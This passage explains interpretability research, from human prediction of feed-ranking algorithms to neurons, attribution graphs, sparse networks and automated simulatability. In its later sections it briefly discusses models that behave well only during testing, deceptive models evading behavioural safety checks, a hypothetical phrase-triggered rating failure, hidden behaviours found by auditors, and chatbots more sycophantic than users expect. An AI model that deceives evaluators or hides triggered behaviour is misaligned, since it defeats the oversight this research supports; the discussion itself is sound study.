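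Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed the four simplified versions to 36 people, without telling them how accurate each was. For every version, at least 92% of answers about how a given condition affects the prediction were correct, but people found the pruned equation harder to understand than the other three. The 14 respondents who worked in finance or risk chose the directional rule 57% of the time and the scorecard or tally 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose the directional rule 18% of the time and the scorecard or tally 72%.

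The survey was small, and nobody in it had to work out a prediction. Respondents couldn't have done so from the wording of the directional rule, which predicts default when interest received is "high" and total payment is "low" but gives no cut-offs and doesn't explain how to combine the features. The scorecard and tally give people everything they need to work out the prediction themselves, but in this study they were much less accurate on three of the four datasets.

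## Can people predict a model that is too large to follow step by step?

Shrinking a model so that people can follow it can make it less accurate, as happened with the scorecards for loans and fraud. That loss would be unnecessary if people only need to predict what a model will do and can do so without following its steps. People already predict many things this way. For example, they know roughly where a thrown ball will land without knowing the physics.

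Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that the same is true of algorithms. If a neural network accurately tells cats from dogs, people can predict its answer by looking at the photograph themselves, even though nobody could work through its millions of weights. This is simulatability in the looser sense from the first section, which requires people to predict the model's output correctly but not to step through its calculation.

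### Available, compact and aligned

According to the theory, people can predict an algorithm's behaviour if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Available:** the concept behind it comes readily to mind. A social media feed that ranked posts by how many bananas the author ate that day would fail.
- **Compact:** its behaviour forms a single chunk. A classifier that flags ten unrelated breeds of dog would fail.
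- **Aligned:** it applies the concept as the person would. A classifier that often mistakes cats for dogs would fail, and so might one that rates humour, because people disagree about what is funny.

"Aligned" usually has a different meaning in AI research, where it describes systems that share human goals.

Popowski and colleagues derive the conditions from three things a person does to predict a system: notice what it responds to, combine these observations into one picture, and use the picture to work out what the system will do. In their theory, the conditions depend on the person as well as the algorithm, but the size of the model doesn't matter. For example, a filter based on US hate-speech law might be one chunk for a constitutional lawyer and a confusing mixture for everyone else.

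### Guessing how a feed ranks posts

To test the theory, Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 people online and assigned each person one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Each post showed its text, date, and number of likes, replies, retweets and views.

Without being told the algorithm's rule, participants first studied a feed for at least a minute. It contained six posts the algorithm had ranked high and six it had ranked low, and participants could ask for more. They then practised on ten pairs of posts, choosing the post in each pair that they thought the algorithm would rank higher and learning whether they were right. The test was another 30 pairs without feedback, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer beyond 15.

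The researchers decided which conditions each algorithm met. These are some examples:

| What the algorithm ranks by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factual tone, according to a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes |
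| How caring the post is, according to a less accurate neural network | Yes | Yes | No |

People were right 85% of the time on average when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 79.6% of the time on the hardest of the five algorithms that met every condition, and 61.6% on the easiest of the other twenty. Meeting only one or two conditions did not significantly improve accuracy.

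The language model in the table is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated each post from 0 to 1 on how much it presented itself as fact. No person could work through GPT-4o's calculation, but people predicted its ratings well. The comma rule takes a few seconds to apply by hand, yet people did little better than chance at predicting its results.

### Finding a rule and following it

People failed on the comma rule because they didn't discover it. Anyone who knew the rule could count the commas and divide, so by Lipton's test it is about as simulatable as a model can be. Across the whole experiment, participants who described their algorithm's rule exactly were right 97.5% of the time.

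Availability therefore matters most to people who have to work out a rule from its results, as social media users usually do, and much less to people who can read the rule. Compactness also matters less to them. Someone who knew the formula with likes, retweets and views could calculate the score of a post with 900 likes, 20 retweets and 10,000 views as (900 − 400) / 10,000 = 0.05. Only alignment is as necessary as before, because knowing that a network is supposed to rate how caring a post is doesn't help people predict its ratings of the posts it gets wrong.

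The "only if" in the theory is therefore too strong for models that people can read, and it is the "if" that challenges the claim that interpretable models must be small.

### Right answers from wrong theories

Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described the true rule or something close to it. Of these, 125 had one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions. About 250 people had those algorithms, so many of them must have predicted well with some other rule in mind.

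They could do this because the rules were correlated. For the posts in the test, ranking by likes gave the same answers as ranking by replies, retweets or views. Ranking by writing quality agreed with ranking by lack of toxicity on 85% of pairs. A participant who thought the writing-quality algorithm only ranked toxic posts lower could have scored about 85%, which was the average score for the predictable algorithms.

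Some successful theories were stranger. One participant ranked shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used the formula with likes, retweets and views. Two others, whose algorithm counted words like "I" and "my", got nearly every answer right by giving a low rank to posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old.

A wrong theory predicts well enough as long as the correlation lasts, but there is no reason to expect 15-day-old posts in next month's feed to lack first-person pronouns. Popowski and colleagues found this problem in an earlier version of the study. People did better than the theory predicted on a simpler ratio, likes divided by views, and their descriptions showed that many were using unrelated rules. When the researchers chose posts without those correlations, accuracy fell.

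This supports their explanation, but they dropped the simple ratio from the final experiment, partly because it was unclear whether a two-feature rule was compact. They acknowledge that they don't know where compactness ends, so the theory is hard to apply to the models that someone might hope to make predictable by simplifying them a little.

### Five algorithms the researchers already knew

Popowski and colleagues used their own judgement to classify the algorithms. They classified a post's focus on achievement as available, because people often discuss how social media rewards success, and its references to time as unavailable. Other researchers might have classified either one differently.

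The five algorithms they picked were the five easiest of the 25 to predict. If their classification had nothing to do with predictability, the chance of this would be 1 in 53,130. However, all five had been in the earlier version of the study, which had already found that people predicted such algorithms better. The 16 algorithms that were new to the final experiment all failed at least one condition. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people struggle to discover a rule when a condition is missing, but it did not use any new algorithm to test the more surprising half of the theory, that people can discover the rule when all the conditions are met.

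A stricter test would measure the conditions separately, before anyone makes predictions. The paper suggests, for example, asking people which rules they would expect a feed to use and comparing an algorithm's ratings with each person's own.

### Easy pairs and rare failures

Every pair in the experiment had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. Only 1 in 32 random pairs would fit that description. People might have found it much harder to choose between two posts that GPT-4o had rated 0.5 and 0.6.

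Even perfect accuracy on ordinary cases would reveal little about rare failures. Suppose a language model rates factual tone as a person would for 999 posts in 1,000, but gives the highest rating to any post that contains a certain phrase. Someone who predicts its ratings from their own idea of factual tone will be right 99.9% of the time and miss every failure. A test of 30 posts has about a 3% chance of including a failure, and it would take about 3,000 posts to raise that chance to 95%.

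Popowski and colleagues accept that people often need to understand a system's internals to detect its errors. In their example, a feed ranks by engagement and demotes inappropriate content. Someone browsing for entertainment needs no more detail than that, but someone who wants to write about recovering from self-harm needs to know exactly what the system treats as inappropriate.

Language models can also fail in ways people would not expect from their successes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after giving a correct definition, they misjudged more than a quarter of examples, and failed 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit one. GPT-4o, for example, explained the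 ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. A person who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually follow it, so anyone who judged GPT-4o as they would judge a person would have wrongly expected its lines to rhyme.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem remains. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested newer reasoning models on puzzles about concepts such as "above and below" and found that they often did not apply a rule consistently across test items. The best model solved 63% of the items.

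A more capable model isn't necessarily easier to predict. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people who have seen some of a model's answers judge where else it will succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the cases people chose to give them, because people's expectations didn't match the models' abilities.

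People may also get the direction of a model's behaviour right but not its degree. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted its traits. The researchers compared these predictions with scores calculated from the model's internal activity. The two were correlated for all 15 traits that could be analysed, but the predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11. People expected the chatbot to be more honest and less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) than the scores indicated. The scores are only estimates of how the chatbot will behave, and the researchers note that their rating scale may have exaggerated the errors.

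### Simulating a decision or a theory

The forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* objects to strict simulation for another reason. A person who could carry out a model's procedure in reasonable time could perform as well as the model, so the standard would exclude any system that outperforms people.

The post's example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose a move by trying out many possible continuations. Programmers understand the method well, but they can't beat a strong program by doing the same search in their heads. If the program plays out 10,000 games of 50 moves each, and a person needs five seconds per move, copying a single decision takes about 29 days without a break.

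A commenter replied that training might produce a very simple rule that nobody had thought of. A five-item scorecard, for example, might predict cancer better than an unaided doctor, yet the doctor could still simulate it by adding up the points by hand. The post's argument therefore applies to systems that do well by doing a lot of calculation, but not to those that rely on a good short rule.

The post proposes separating two kinds of simulatability. *Decision simulatability* means a person can step through the procedure and reach the same output for any input. *Theory simulatability* means a person can study an algorithm for a few hours, put the material away, and then run it with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Tree search is theory simulatable because a person can remember the method, but a large neural network is not, because nobody can remember its weights.

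Commenters on the post pointed out that people can't follow a large decision tree either, because nobody could remember all its conditions. One also argued that a person who knew the training data and procedure could rebuild a network on paper. The post's author replied that this would make the training transparent but not the model. Lipton makes the same distinction by treating algorithmic transparency as a separate category.

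Someone who knows only that a feed favours a factual tone cannot reproduce GPT-4o's calculation or describe how it works, but they have a concept that usually gives the same answer. The forum discussion raises a similar problem with neural networks that developers train to resemble small decision trees. A commenter asked what happens if the tree agrees with the network in 85–90% of cases and something goes wrong in the rest, and the author had no good answer.

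### When a prediction is enough

Predicting a model's typical behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as guessing which posts a feed will promote or deciding whether to give a chatbot a routine task that is easy to check. But a loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to see how the model calculated it, even if they predicted it correctly.

A familiar concept can even hide a fault in a model. A doctor who thought the pneumonia model measured how ill a patient was would probably have predicted most of its scores. They would also have expected asthma to raise the predicted risk, but the model lowered it.

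*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) uses a barometer to explain the difference between predicting something and understanding its mechanism. A barometer's reading helps predict the weather but doesn't cause it, so moving the needle by hand won't change the weather. Prediction may be enough for situations that people can test, but a new kind of intervention requires some understanding of the mechanism. A developer needs that understanding to change one behaviour of a model without disturbing others.

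People can still learn a lot about a mechanism from behaviour if they vary the conditions. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats, so the result alone doesn't distinguish them. They also cite research on simulated walking robots in which a simple controller that didn't use its sensors performed about as well as complex learned ones. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working. This showed that the controllers worked differently, without anyone having to read their weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also warns against strictly separating behaviour from mechanism, because the search for a mechanism usually starts with a careful description of behaviour.

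Such tests are less reliable if a system behaves well only during testing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people will have to see inside AI models much more clearly to address risks such as deception. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive models, but that it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are good enough to make up for this weakness.

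Rare failures are another reason to study the mechanism. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, wants to use a model's internal structure to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, instead of waiting for one to appear in a sample of its behaviour. Its researchers have proposed that, for any network design, some method of this kind can do at least as well as sampling on average across random networks. They report that their methods often do far better than sampling on the quantities they have studied, but these results may not hold for trained models, which are not random networks.

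## What do these limits mean for neural networks with many internal features?

Someone who wants to find a network's rare failures may have to look inside it, but its internal quantities may mean nothing to a person, and there are far too many of them to read. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in total, according to Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*. Someone who spent one minute on each neuron, eight hours a day, would need more than 900 days.

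### Neurons, components and sparse features

A neuron's activation is the number it passes on. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every neuron has a new activation for each token.

Anthropic (2023) judged that individual neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across several of them.

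If that is right, principal components of the activations don't help much. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three concepts, which rarely occur together:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Two neurons have at most two principal components, so the three concepts can't each have their own. If the concepts are equally common, the choice of components is also arbitrary, as it is for two uncorrelated features.

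A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that can have more features than the layer has neurons. It turns the layer's activations, $x$, into feature activations, $a$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i.$$

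The first part penalises errors in rebuilding $x$, and the second penalises active features. This second penalty works like the lasso, but it reduces the number of features active on one input instead of the number of nonzero weights. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features as long as few of them are active at a time.

In the example, three features could use the rows of the table as their weights. French text gives the first feature a value of 1 and the other two −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. A person can name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. The method depends on the concepts rarely occurring together. If a text contains both French and code, their contributions to the two neurons add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the first two features each get a value of 0.5 instead of 1.

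This made sparse autoencoders more attractive than neurons or principal components, and many researchers switched to them after 2023. But researchers who use them are studying an approximation of the network, which may miss some of what the network does.

### The return to neurons

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons had been readable all along. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination.

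Estimates of neuron interpretability have risen sharply. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. More recent estimates count each neuron as two "poles", because strong positive and strong negative activations can mean different things. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

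Better tools and better models account for part of the change, and so does a broader idea of what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop might see two unrelated jobs instead of one job with an offshoot. Weak activations also make jobs harder to count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the 90% depends on where one sets the thresholds for cases like these, so it is best to treat it as a rough estimate.

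Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic using a different method. They studied what a neuron contributes to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes it fire. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, a running total that later layers use as input, and the researchers estimated which words this addition makes more likely. For example, one neuron in a Llama model makes "John" more likely both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, although the two inputs have little else in common.

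Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have more than one meaning, since it could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

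Readable neurons can be useful even if nobody reads all of them, just as the pneumonia team needed to read only the weight on asthma. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

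Researchers haven't settled the question. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson still described neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They also point out that even perfectly readable features would have to pass information through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two features that never interact in real text can still have a large weight between them. A person who reads that weight will see a relationship that plays no useful part in the model's behaviour. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

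### How many neurons does one token need?

Even if Cammarata is right about meaning, a person still has to cope with the number of neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons matter. Their model sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

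inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
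| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. At one second per neuron, a person would take about 79 hours to go through the neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for one token.

These numbers probably overstate how much a person has to read to explain a particular answer. The test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, whether or not they affect that answer, and requires the model's predictions to stay nearly as good in general. Explaining one behaviour can take far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. Researchers call such a set of neurons and the connections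 between them a circuit.

### From ten million features to one diagram

With Anthropic's best-known method for finding circuits, researchers have to remove a lot before a person can read the result. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input instead of rebuilding activations. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on each token.

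One of their prompts is "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". To explain this output, they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on each token, the tokens themselves, the possible outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Its edges show how much each node adds to or subtracts from a later one. For this prompt, each feature's value is the sum of its incoming edges, provided the sum passes a threshold. A person could therefore check a feature's value by adding, as with the credit score in the first section.

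A complete graph has far too many edges for that, sometimes millions even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune it, ranking nodes by their influence on the output along every path:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Here $A$ holds each node's share of the direct input to each other node, $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, and so on. Suppose features for the word "Security" provide 10% of the output's direct input. They also provide 30% of the input to a "say SG" feature, which provides 60% of the output's direct input. Their total influence is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.28. The calculation ignores whether an influence is positive or negative, so a feature that suppresses the answer can rank as high as one that promotes it.

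The researchers then keep the most influential nodes until these account for a chosen share of the total influence. For the "SG" prompt, the choice makes a large difference:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors and pruned nodes. Default pruning typically removes about 90% of nodes, so the full graph for this prompt probably had around 550. This is a small example, and many graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning, which Ameisen and colleagues call too much information to interpret all at once.

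In the last step, the researchers group nodes by hand into "supernodes". The published diagram shows a similar prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers put them in one box. Six more features form a box labelled "say D_". Arrows lead from the boxes for the three words, through boxes such as "say DA_", to "say DAG".

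A supernode helps the reader in roughly the way a chunk helps memory. Someone who already knows how acronyms work can follow the finished diagram in a minute. But the researchers had to form the groups themselves, and none of the automatic methods they tried was adequate. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, presented in 2026, reports that a language model can do the grouping about as well as people, according to automated measures.

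### What the diagram leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem, out of some diagrams. They don't measure how much of the behaviour the remaining boxes explain, so the completeness figures above apply to the pruned graphs, not the published diagrams.

Grouping can also hide what a feature does on other prompts. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, one group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. This doesn't harm the explanation of why the model says "basketball", but a reader who took the group's label as the feature's meaning would be wrong about most of its uses.

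Labels can be wrong too. For addition problems, the researchers could plot a feature's activity for every pair of numbers below 100, and the plots exposed mistakes in labels based only on samples of text. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They suspect such errors are much more common in vaguer areas, such as among the many features related to refusing a request.

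The graphs leave out some of the most important steps. Language models use a mechanism called attention to select which earlier tokens to draw information from, and the method takes these selections as given. When a model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, its graph shows that it copied the letter from option B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a model may give an answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

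The researchers gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas, a set of online notes on the work. The published cases are probably better than average, since Ameisen and colleagues focused on prompts where attention was not central. In other cases, they say, their graphs were "essentially useless" because they did not explain attention.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

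Another approach is to train a network that needs less pruning. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models for Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

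The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. To remove a node, they froze it at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall prediction loss. The model could still do a task when everything outside the circuit was frozen, but removing only the circuit severely damaged its performance.

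In the simplest published case, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the answer. A person can follow the whole circuit without grouping its parts.

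Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, even though they had chosen tasks that looked simple. A small circuit can also have many connections that its task doesn't use. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which matter for the task. The main components of a circuit that closes lists have 283, and parts that the short description omits have another 1,217. The researchers think they could have understood the quotation-mark circuit without knowing its task, but probably not the list-closing circuit.

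A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Making a neural network readable this way has much larger drawbacks than using the scorecards and short equations of the earlier sections. A sparse network takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary one of similar ability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a model as capable as the best ordinary ones.

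They hope instead to use sparse networks to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's value for "type of quotation mark" and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar attempt on a second task had a weaker effect.

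### Predicting a network from its circuit

Circuit researchers mostly test their graphs against the network rather than with readers. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, switched off features one at a time and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graph assigned. The correlation was 0.72 across 20 prompts. This is good evidence that the graphs describe something real, but a person might not be able to work out those effects from a graph.

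Gao and colleagues came closest to testing simulatability when they used the list-closing circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. To estimate how deeply the list is nested, it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold.

In an invented example, a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, its average falls to 0.05 and the model wrongly closes it with one bracket. If a comment before a flat list contains a stray opening bracket, the average might be 2/12, or about 0.17, and the model wrongly closes the list with two.

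Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and both occurred in the full sparse model. Making lists longer also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Someone who had only the label "counting brackets" would have predicted the model's usual answers correctly but missed these failures, much like the participants who predicted social media feeds from a familiar concept.

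It is still one circuit, and the people making the predictions had spent a day analyzing it. Predictions from larger graphs can be less exact. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91.

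Asking outsiders to predict an output from its own attribution graph would prove little, because the graph already shows the output. They would need to predict how the output changes when the prompt changes. A second group would need to make the same predictions without the graph, like the people given a black box in the apartment experiments. Without that comparison, a high score might reflect only what people already know about acronyms or addition.

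Tigges and colleagues tested whether written descriptions of neurons support predictions, but a language model made the predictions. Given a description, it could tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the language model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was removed, substituting these simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair at best.

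## Can a language model do the simulating in place of a person?

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict a model by giving it to people and counting their correct predictions. Increasingly, they give it to a language model instead, which they call automated simulatability. This method can show that an explanation contains information about the model, but it is much weaker evidence that a person could use that information.

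### The cost of asking people

The 2020 experiment by Hase and Bansal shows how little a careful human test can measure. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted a classifier's outputs, then saw explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Half the classifier's answers were wrong, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

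The experiment tested five kinds of explanation on film reviews and income records. Only two clearly helped. LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single case, raised accuracy on income records by about 11 points. The other, which pointed to a similar known case, raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 10 points. The students gave more than 2,100 answers, but these were spread over so many conditions that most estimates had a margin of error of 8 to 13 points, too wide to detect a real gain of five points.

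Asking people which explanations they like is cheaper, but the students' ratings did not predict whether an explanation had helped them.

Language models can answer far more questions than a person can. For *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.26 million predictions from five language models. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 10,000 hours.

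Networks also have too many parts for people to check. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI, including Cammarata, had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in an older model, GPT-2. GPT-4 then used each description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The researchers scored each description by how well the predictions matched the neuron's real activity.

### Subtracting what the simulator already knew

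A simulator may predict a model well without any explanation, so the usual score is a difference:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Suppose a simulator predicts a lender's decisions for 100 applicants. It gets 70 right without an explanation and 79 right with one, so the gain is 9 points. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which here is 30 points, to get 0.30. A simulator that improves from 90 to 95 gains 5 points but scores 0.50 on this second measure, because it makes half as many mistakes.

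Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that if a machine does the simulating in place of a person, the best possible explanation would be a complete list of the model's weights, since the machine could copy them and predict every output. An explanation can also encode the model's answer, for example by highlighting the first word of every review the model calls positive and the second word of every review it calls negative.

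To prevent this, they allowed only explanations people can read, such as highlighted words. Their simulators, called students, saw explanations while learning but not during the test. They also used students built differently from the model being explained, so those students could not copy its weights.

### Testing what models say about themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in words, and researchers use counterfactual simulation to test these explanations. An early version of the test by Yanda Chen and others (2024) measured the simulator's accuracy only when it had the explanation, so it could not show how much the explanation had added. Some of its questions also couldn't be answered from the explanation alone. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The simulator then has to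 predict how the model would answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

Mayne and colleagues took their questions from real records instead. A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The simulator then predicts the model's answer for another patient who differs in only one or two features. Across 18 models, explanations raised the simulators' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the largest gain possible.

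About nine-tenths of this gain remained when the researchers swapped in explanations of the same answers by models from other families, so most of it did not depend on self-knowledge. A sensible reason for an answer seems to help a simulator whichever model writes it. The rest of the gain is some evidence of self-knowledge, since a model's own explanations helped more even when the other models were stronger.

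Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested whether simulators use the explanations they get. It repeated and extended experiments from ConSim, an earlier method. The simulators were four language models: Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4. They had to predict the outputs of classifiers that sorted text from six datasets, including film reviews, news and short biographies.

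Some prompts gave only the task and the class names. Others added 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, and some of these also included an explanation, given as concepts, important words or written reasons. The simulator then predicted the classifier's output for 20 new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the researchers balanced the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

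Explanations made little difference. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally added one to three points, and written reasons gave no reliable gain. Llama did worse with explanations than without them.

On several datasets, simulators given only the class names scored above 70%. A simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%, so these simulators must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts misled both. On one set of film reviews, the simulators judged the reviews themselves instead of simulating the classifier. Given only the class names, they gave the true answer more than 90% of the time, and they agreed with the classifier about half the time whatever the prompt contained.

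The quality of the concepts hardly affected the scores either. To explain how a classifier recognised dentists, one method listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" as evidence for the class, while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. The two methods had the same average score on the set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers even when it disagreed with them generally lowered scores.

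A small gain could mean that the explanation contained nothing new, or that the simulator didn't use the useful information it had. The researchers think the second is more likely, because they saw the same pattern with three kinds of explanation and three simulators, but they say their results don't prove it. Explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

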